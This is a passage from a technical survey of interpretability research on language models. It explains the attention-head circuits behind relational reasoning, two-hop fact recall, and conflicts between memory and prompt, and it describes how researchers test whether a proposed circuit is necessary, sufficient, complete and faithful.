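4. Their output makes the predicting heads attend to "dog" as well, and the predicting heads write "animal".

The first three steps find the item, and the last retrieves its attribute. Induction heads 12.8 and 15.47 and pre-predicting head 18.13 took part whether the model had to give an object's kind, an object's use or a city's country, but the predicting heads differed for each relation, which supports this division. The last step resembles attribute extraction, and by then the vector at "dog" probably contains "animal".

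Each prompt also begins with one solved example, and other heads carry a signal from its answer to the final position. This signal differs between affirmative and negative examples, and it activates different heads for step 2 in each case.

On the hardest tasks, several kinds of head in the circuit attended less to the right items than on the easiest. When Ni and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the right items, Vicuna 33B came close to Llama 3 70B on affirmative tasks and outperformed it on negative ones. A milder intervention, which copied the best-fitting attention pattern from another head in the same model, helped less. These results and GPT-4's errors suggest that models fail on GAR mainly because they select the wrong item, even when they can recall its attributes.

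### True and False heads

In the yes-or-no tasks, the model judges a statement such as "Mary has a kind of animal". Four heads in Vicuna 33B respond to whether two routes lead to the same pair. One route goes from "animal" back to "dog", and so to Mary's pair. The other goes from "Mary" in the statement to the earlier "Mary" in that pair. Earlier heads bring the results of these routes into the query at "animal" and the key at "Mary". When the results match, heads 14.18 and 14.46, which Ni and colleagues call True heads, attend from "animal" to "Mary".

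If the statement says "fruit" instead, the first route leads to the apple and John, while the second still leads to Mary and the dog. The mismatch activates two False heads, 15.51 and 14.0. A later MLP layer converts the signal into "Yes" or "No".

To test these heads, Ni and colleagues forced the appropriate kind to attend in this way and switched off the other kind. Average accuracy on three tasks rose by 17 percentage points in Vicuna 7B, 14 in Vicuna 13B and 6 in Vicuna 33B, which had less room to improve. The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose which heads to activate, so these gains show how much the heads influence the answer but not that the models could have done better unaided.

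The reverse test better shows how much the model depends on the heads. Ni and colleagues took 330 statements that Vicuna 33B had judged correctly and activated the wrong kind of head. This reversed 131 of the judgements, reducing accuracy to 60%. More than half of the "Yes" answers changed, but only about a third of the "No" answers did. Since most judgements stayed the same, the model apparently has other ways to reach them.

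The signal also appears outside GAR. A small classifier that used only the attention strengths of these four heads reached 87% on a standard dataset of sentence pairs that either agree or contradict each other, and 86% on true and false factual statements. Vicuna 33B itself scored 97% and 90%. The classifier learned from labelled examples in each dataset, so its success does not show that the model uses the four heads for these tasks.

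### Two stored facts in one pass

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". The prompt contains neither the answer nor the name of the state, so the model needs two stored facts. Researchers call this two-hop recall and call Texas, which connects the facts, the bridge entity. The proposed sequence is:

1. Early layers at "Dallas" work out that the state is Texas.
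2. Attention heads in the middle layers carry this result to the final position.
3. Later layers use it to look up the capital, Austin.

In this prompt, the first relation comes before its subject, so the model can use "the state containing" when it processes "Dallas". It can't do this in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the relation comes after the subject. Each layer processes a token only once, so the layers that look up the capital of Texas have to come after those that find Texas.

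A model could also skip Texas by learning a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They formed a hypothesis using an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another, and tested it by changing the features in the model. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give an answer that was not a capital.

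In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the second lookup must have used the representation of the state. The test does not measure how much the normal answer depends on this route, because the direct route was also active. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas prompt is one of the successes they selected.

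### How often both steps occur

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used 45,595 prompts of 52 types to look for the two steps. One prompt asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity.

For the first step, they passed the vector at the end of the singer's description through the unembedding matrix and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. They then checked whether this score was higher for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for a description of someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'".

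For the second step, they moved the vector $x$ in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$x(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x\,\text{recall}(x)$$

If the model uses the bridge entity, a small increase in $\alpha$ should make its predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often Llama 2 models passed each test at the best layer.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
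|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. Llama 2 7B passed both tests for at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This is close to $0.71 \times 0.64 \approx 0.45$, the rate expected if the two results were independent. Passing the first test therefore seems to have barely raised the chance of passing the second.

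The results behind these averages vary widely by type of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests more than 64% of the time, the rate expected if it passed each test independently 80% of the time. The second test counts a tiny shift towards the right predictions as much as a large one, so it can detect a route that contributes little to the answer.

### Finding the bridge too late

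In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where each step happens. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To reduce shortcuts, they excluded prompts that a model could still answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

They inserted vectors from these prompts into a second prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity a vector represents. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, at the end of the phrase describing it in the original prompt. The final answer first appeared at layer 16.9 on average, at the prompt's last position. These averages cover only prompts that the model answered correctly and entities that the method could decode, which were about half of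 the bridge entities and 71% of the answers.

Failures may occur because the model finds John Lennon only after the layers that could supply his wife's name have run. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The vector could then pass through the intervening layers a second time, with no information from outside the model.

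The table covers six models. The repair rates are for questions that the model got wrong even though it knew both facts.

| | Bridge first appears, right answers | Bridge first appears, wrong answers | Repaired at end of description | Repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
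| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repairs show that in many of these failures the model had the knowledge it needed. They fit the "too late" explanation, but a second pass through some layers could also help in other ways, such as by strengthening a weak representation. The timing evidence is less consistent, since the bridge entity appeared later when the model answered wrongly in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

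The repair rates also depend on a lenient criterion. A question counts as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produces the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has up to 496 such combinations. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work.

### Facts learned separately

A model may answer two-step questions about famous people and places from memory, having read the complete fact somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by fine-tuning four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-step questions about 450 of these chains of facts. For another 243 chains, it included only the separate facts.

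All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts. They also did well on the 243 unpractised questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Balesni and colleagues tested the "too late" explanation by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second, so that the facts should be available in the right order. The model still failed to combine them. The researchers also argue that about half of the fact pairs would be in the right order by chance, so if order were the only problem, accuracy in the original experiment would have been around 50%. The staged training is an imperfect test because it also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts.

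Llama 3 8B did better in other conditions, answering some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. In the first case, the model may simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing. Questions that combine a newly learned fact with one the model already knew give stronger evidence of two-step reasoning. For example, after learning an invented person's favourite programming language, the model had to say who created that language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing anything first. It knew about 65% of the second facts, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

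#### An answer to say or an entity to read

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both the output of one lookup and the input to another. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training shapes a vector that makes it output "Hay". That vector may not work as the input for looking up where Hay was born.

Two studies support this idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial data can learn the two facts with unrelated features and so fail to connect them. Adding a trivial task to the training data, mapping each bridge entity to itself, made two-step answers possible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly even when the model failed, but that upper layers had mostly learned to turn this representation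 into an output. Its remedy, similar to back-patching, is a recurrent style of training that lets the model reuse its reasoning circuit.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested the idea in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a false fact, such as that a person is a citizen of Japan, a model would state the new citizenship but often fail to name Japan's head of state when asked for the head of state of the person's country. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vector at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" was no closer to the model's usual representation of Japan after fine-tuning than before.

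Shi replaced this vector with the one the original model produces for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". On questions phrased as sentences to complete, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from at most 28% to at least 54%. Inserting the vector for an unrelated entity did not help. The model could therefore perform the second lookup once it had the bridge entity in the right form.

Shi then added a term to the training loss that produces this form directly:

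$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the end of the description and $e$ is the original model's vector for the new entity in the same layer. A second term keeps the answers for other people unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 213 two-step questions.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before training | 54% | 51% | 52% |
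| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New facts, with the added terms | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The models combined the new facts more often than the original ones, probably because the added term gives the second lookup a cleaner representation than the model usually produces. Inserting the clean vector into the untrained Qwen2.5 7B also raised its accuracy on the sentence-completion questions from 51% to 68%. A poorly formed bridge therefore explains some failures on facts from ordinary training too, but the model still got about a third of the questions wrong with a clean one.

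In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, the clean vector helped when Shi inserted it in layers 2 to 10 but not in late layers. The two explanations are compatible, since the bridge entity has to be in a usable form and arrive early enough.

### Answering at once and reasoning in writing

More recent models combine stored facts in one pass much more often. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models released up to the end of 2025. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer.) The questions connect unrelated facts through numbers, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Few texts would mention both facts together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

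GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. The table gives results for two later models. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The filler contains no useful information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. In a standard transformer, filler does not add layers, so it cannot lengthen the chain of lookups that fits into one pass. It still helps, which suggests that the number of layers is not the only limit.

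The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not turn off that model's written reasoning. He began the answer for the model, counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

A related test compares adding two recalled numbers with using their sum to look up another fact. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 89% of the time, but it named the element whose atomic number was the sum only 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, given the question five times in a row, fell from 86% to 7%. The two lookups needed for the sum can happen in parallel, but naming the element takes a further lookup that depends on their result. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but this is unlikely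 to explain such large drops.

Chains are easier when the prompt supplies the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the possible facts for each step, so that it only had to match strings. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of those with four steps. Even this is hard for smaller or older models. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to guess when a prompt contained distracting premises alongside a chain such as "Socrates is human" and "All humans are mortal". A three-layer transformer trained on similar problems in the paper also guessed at first, then suddenly learned to ignore the distracting premises and reached 100% accuracy.

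Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty with stored facts. Once a model has written "Texas", the next forward pass receives the word as an ordinary token, in the form that the second lookup needs, and can use every layer again. In Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, this is also why a model that writes out intermediate answers needs much less storage. On Greenblatt's questions, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when both had to answer immediately, but with written reasoning Opus 4.5 was right 96.8% of the time.

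## What separates copying, recall and relational reasoning

Copying, recall and relational reasoning differ in what the model must find in the prompt and what it must supply from its weights. In relational reasoning the answer can come from either place, so the table lists three forms of relational reasoning separately. The last row is the relational loop from the previous section.

| Behaviour | Source of the answer | Source of the relation | Main components | What breaks it |
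|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Prompt | Order of neighbouring tokens in the prompt | Previous-token and induction heads | No earlier copy of the current token |
| Recalling a fact | Weights | Named in the prompt, stored in the weights | Early layers at the subject (mostly MLPs), later attention heads | No stored fact, or a contradiction in the prompt |
| Finding what is in box B | Prompt | Pairings stated in the prompt | Heads that locate the pair, heads that copy from it | Exchanged binding IDs, long lists |
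| Continuing an ABA pattern | Prompt | Roles inferred from examples | Symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads | Too few examples |
| Naming the kind of thing Mary has | Weights | One relation in the prompt, one in the weights | Heads that select the item, heads that retrieve its attribute | Selecting the wrong item |

The behaviours look most alike in their final step. In every row, a later attention head attends to an item in the prompt and writes information about it. The behaviours differ in how the head comes to attend to that item, and in whether it writes a copy of the item or one of its attributes.

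### Three changes to a prompt

Simple changes to a prompt can help to tell the behaviours apart, because the accounts in the table predict different results.

Suppose we replace every word with a random token, using the same replacement each time a word recurs. Induction should still work, because it depends only on matching tokens. The model should also still mostly complete the ABA pattern, since symbolic induction heads respond to a token's role in the pattern. Recall should fail, because the weights contain no facts about a random string. In the box prompt, renaming the objects should matter little. But if we also replace "is in" and "contains", the model can rely only on the order of the items.

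A prompt can contradict a stored fact, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". Recall predicts "Paris", while induction predicts "Rome". Relational reasoning, which would treat the first sentence as a statement about the tower, should also produce "Rome", so this prompt cannot distinguish it from copying. Asking a question in different words is a better test because there is no repeated sentence to continue.

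Finally, we can keep the same tokens but change how they are related. If we exchange "apple" and "pear" in "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B. Box B contains", the answer should change from "pear" to "apple". Literal induction would not produce this change, because "contains" has no earlier copy in either version. But rearranging tokens can also change induction's output. In 71, 12, 905, 33, 71, 12, exchanging the first 12 with 905 changes the continuation from 905 to 33.

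### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this conflict with 62,992 prompts about capitals. A typical prompt contains the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Models gave the stored answer (Warsaw in this example) more often when they were larger, when the country was common in Pythia's training text, and when the false capital was a common one such as Beijing. Induction alone does not predict the effect of the false capital's frequency, because an induction head should copy a common name as readily as a rare one.

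Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favour one of the answers. In Pythia 1.4B, head 7 in layer 15 raised the logit of the stored capital. When they multiplied the head's value vectors by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of stored answers fell from 43% to 4%. Multiplying by zero would have removed the head's contribution, but multiplying by a negative number reverses it. The result shows how much this head can change the answer, but overstates how much it normally contributes.

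Pushing the model towards its stored knowledge was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since MLP layers hold much of the knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall.

The head's OV circuit mainly promotes geographical words. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact, because it made answers from memory and answers from the prompt both less common. The head is therefore not a general switch between memory and prompt.

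#### Suppressing the copied answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer (here "Google") a higher logit than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases, and Pythia 6.9B did so in about 70%. Attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the difference between the two logits.

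In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 strongly promoted the false answer, "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer, "Apple", but only by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit. The first three heads are the name movers from the circuit for Mary and John, and the other two are negative name movers from the same circuit. GPT-2 small therefore uses the same heads to copy and suppress words in both tasks.

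In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues increased the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer fivefold. The model then predicted the true answer over the false one in 50% of prompts, up from 4%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the rate from 30% to 50%. In GPT-2 small, the change works by weakening copying, with little sign that it strengthens recall.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in both models but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model recalled correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 sentences. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the data again, then replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. The table shows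 how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, out of the cases where it gave either the true or the false one.

| | Unchanged model | Attention of the two heads multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 5% | 46% |
| Question | 50% | 94% |

Asking a question was about as effective as changing the heads. This fits the prediction that much of the preference for "Google" comes from continuing a repeated sentence. The comparison is not exact because the two rows use somewhat different sets of facts. The 94% also leaves out more than 1,300 questions to which the altered model gave some other answer. Those answers are further evidence that the two heads suppress copying without supplying the fact.

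Some answers that seem to come from memory may also be copies. More than half of the original prompts are about vehicles or computers, and many product names contain the company's name, so the model can copy "Honda" from "Honda Aviator" without recalling anything. In most other subject areas, the model still favored the false answer after the two heads were changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most important heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

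#### Newer models and other wordings

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models and added five other relations. Larger models again tended to give stored answers more often (rank correlation 0.53). The effect of a country's frequency appeared in only 17 of the models and vanished in Qwen3 14B and 32B. These two models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned capitals well, but Fouilhé and colleagues had to estimate frequency from other texts because Qwen's training data are not public.

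Wording often affected the answers more than model size did. In Qwen3 14B, changing only the form of the question shifted how often the model gave the stored answer by 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text lowered that rate in many newer models. In all 31 models, a coherent passage supporting the false claim made the model more likely to accept it.

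Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no stored answer that could compete, so the repetition does not show that copying has overcome recall.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when models received a single source of context and no reminder of what they already knew, four out of five followed the context at least 94% of the time, whether their certainty was low or high. These results suggest that no model has a fixed preference for memory or prompt, and that measuring a conflict with one template gives little evidence about how models handle other wordings.

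### Copying known pairs without inferring an order

A model can also solve every training example of a relational task by copying, without learning the relation. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies transitive inference, which means concluding that A > C from A > B and B > C.

A small two-layer transformer without MLPs was trained on sequences that ranked seven images, A to G. Each sequence used a new ranking, so the model had to learn it from the prompt. The prompt gave every pair of neighbours in the ranking, in both orders, with a label for which image ranked higher. During training, the question was always about one of these pairs, but at test time it could also be about images further apart in the ranking.

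After about 12,000 steps, the model suddenly became accurate on neighbouring pairs, but it did not infer the order of pairs such as B and D. It did better than chance on pairs that included A or G, but this requires no inference because the model can learn to favour any image that always ranks higher, as A does.

The model formed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second. The induction heads can find an earlier occurrence of the pair B and C and copy the label after it, but the pair B and D has not appeared before. To test the induction heads, Geerts and colleagues kept only two second-layer heads at a time. One was always head 4, which the model needed even though it showed little induction, and they varied the other. Accuracy was higher when the other head showed stronger induction. Adding MLP layers still did not produce transitive inference.

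The architecture can infer the order when training requires it. Geerts and colleagues showed this by including more distant pairs in the training questions. Without those pairs, both copying and transitive inference fit the training data, and the model learned copying.

The result was different when the order stayed the same in every sequence, so that the model could store it in its weights. Training on neighbours alone then led to transitive inference, and accuracy was higher for images further apart in the ranking. A model first trained on linear regression problems also inferred new orders from the prompt, and it had no clear induction circuit. Geerts and colleagues explain this by the kind of representation that regression favours, in which each item $i$ has a single number $r_i$:

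$$r_A > r_B \ \text{ and }\ r_B > r_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A > r_C$$

Once the items are on a line, the model can compare any two of them directly, without chaining the pairs together.

Geerts and colleagues then gave seven language models ordering problems that matched or contradicted real-world facts, such as a whale being larger than a goldfish. In all but the smallest model, a prompt to imagine the items on a number line gave better results than a prompt to imagine them on a circle. The difference was larger when the order contradicted the facts. This fits the results from the small transformers, but no one has traced the circuits involved in the language models. The circle prompt may also have given worse results simply because it was confusing.

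### Inferring which fact to recall

The prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," should continue with "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country, then recall which country the Parthenon is in. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning the facts is enough to do this.

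Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial texts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. Every text described one subject, and the words between the subject and an attribute indicated which kind of attribute came next. The model learned the facts but had almost zero accuracy on lists like the one above, which contain no such words. When the researchers trained it further on lists covering half of the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half. It had already learned those facts from the texts, so the further training added the ability to work out which one to retrieve.

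An even simpler model suggests how this works. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that two attention heads can combine to give the answer. For the Parthenon, a relation head adds 1 to the score of every country, and a subject head subtracts 1 from everything that is not an attribute of the Parthenon:

| | Greece | Italy | Year the Parthenon was built | Year the Colosseum was built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
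| Relation head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject head | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

This is a form of additive recall. Before the extra training, the relation head attends to a word that names the relation. Afterwards, it can attend to "Canada" and "Italy" in the examples and promote all countries. The facts stored in the subject head do not need to change. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that a few training steps can produce this change. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every possible answer appears in the new training data, so it covers new subjects but not new answers.

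The experiment separates storing a fact from inferring that a prompt requires it. It does not show that language models need a separate training stage to do both, because ordinary text, unlike the artificial texts, contains lists and tables from which a model could learn to infer the relation.

### Shared and separate components

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues report that recall and reasoning use partly separate circuits. They compared activations on 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, then disabled the components most associated with each kind.

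| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

We would expect this pattern from separate circuits, but the sample is very small. With 30 questions of each kind, the two main effects amount to about four or five questions each.

The two sets of questions also differ in more than the need to reason. A recall question might ask for the capital of France, while some reasoning questions require translating sentences into Chickasaw, a Native American language. Different heads could be active because of the prompt's language or length. Another reasoning question states that France is in Europe before asking which continent Paris is in, so the model could copy the answer.

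The paper's broader claims go beyond its results. Its abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5 7B. It places recall mainly in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones, but the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25. The results do support the claim that somewhat different components mattered for these two sets of questions.

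#### Reuse across tasks

There is better evidence that tasks share components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the task about Mary and John with one about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. The second task's prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

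Of the 32 attention heads that were important for either task, 25 were important for both. Choosing each task's heads at random from the model's 384 would give an expected overlap of about two. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these two groups. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads collect information about the object in the question and direct the mover heads towards its colour.

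GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, because its inhibition heads did not single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This intervention required knowing which colours were wrong, but the result shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works in both tasks.

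Recall shares less of its circuit with these tasks, mostly the part near the end. When GPT-2 Medium named a country's capital, 4 of the 7 heads that moved the answer also took part in the other two tasks. Across the whole recall circuit, which includes many MLP layers, only 4 of 16 components did. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds a similar division in GPT-2 small. Head 9.8 can turn a country into its capital using its own weights, while head 10.0, a name mover, is active both in recall and in tasks that depend only on the prompt.

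The overlap may shrink in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the name task with the equivalent ten for the colour task. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the heads in GPT-2 XL still copied words in both tasks. A larger model may have more heads that can do the same job. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming that a circuit will or will not be reused in a new setting.

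#### Does the architecture make circuits smaller?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention affects how concentrated a circuit is. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. Venkatesh removed heads one after another until the model lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table shows how many removals this took.

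| | Mary and John | Repeated random tokens | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The contrast is large, but the design does not isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training methods. The factual prompts differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions.

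The removals are also not equivalent, because six or seven heads in Qwen share one set of values, and removing that set affects all of them at once. Qwen would therefore seem more concentrated by this measure even if the same number of heads took part in the computation. The number of removals also depends on the choice of facts, and for Pythia 6.9B it fell from 93 to 4 when the test used all the facts that the model itself could recall.

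In both of these Qwen models, the most important head for names and for facts was in the first layer. Removing it may damage early processing that every task needs, rather than a circuit for recall or choosing a name. The controls removed heads in other layers, so they do not rule this out. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values, remove the same number of heads from each, and measure how much each removal worsens predictions on unrelated text.

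## How a circuit claim is tested

When patching one MLP layer's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the answer towards "Paris", it is tempting to conclude that this layer looks up the landmark's city. But the experiment shows what happens during an intervention, while the conclusion is about an ordinary forward pass. Getting from one to the other requires several further claims:

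1. The change affected the answer through the route that the researcher has in mind.
2. The model also uses this route when nobody intervenes.
3. The proposed circuit does most of the work and leaves out nothing important.
4. The description of what each component does is correct.
5. No other description fits the evidence equally well.
6. The same account holds for other prompts of this kind.

A circuit can pass a strict test of one of these claims and still fail another.

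### Necessary, sufficient, complete and minimal

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour gets worse without it. It is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers replace the outputs of the rest of the model. Faithfulness is usually a numerical measure of sufficiency.

Wang and colleagues defined two stricter requirements for their circuit for the Mary and John task. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(S)$ be the logit difference when only the components in $S$ keep their own outputs.

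- **Completeness:** removing any part $K$ of the circuit should leave the circuit and the full model with similar results, so that $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some part $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a clear difference, so that $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ is far from $F(C \setminus K)$.

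These definitions matter most when a model has backups. Suppose heads A and B can each produce the answer alone. A circuit containing only A is sufficient but not necessary, because B takes over when A is removed. It is also incomplete, since removing A destroys the circuit's answer but not the full model's. A circuit with both heads is complete, but removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so one has to remove B first to see that A belongs in the circuit.

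A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test completeness only on a sample of them. Definitions also vary between papers. Barez and colleagues, for example, use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. They add that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits show that the tests can identify a correct circuit,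 so the mixed results for the others probably reflect real departures from the ideal.

### Calculating a faithfulness score

A common formula compares the circuit with two reference points:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when every component has its output from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the corrupted run and 3.1 for the circuit, the score is

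$$\frac{3.1 - (-0.5)}{3.5 - (-0.5)} = \frac{3.6}{4.0} = 0.9$$

Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 0.89 here. The two methods can disagree much more. If the corrupted run had a logit difference of 2.5, the normalised score would fall to 0.6, while the ratio would stay at 0.89.

A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the answer more strongly than the full model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia 70M. Adding more features moved the score slowly and unevenly towards 1, so the original circuit probably lacked components that suppress the answer. An average near 1 can also hide failures, since a circuit that scores 1.8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 0.9.

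### Finding and checking circuits

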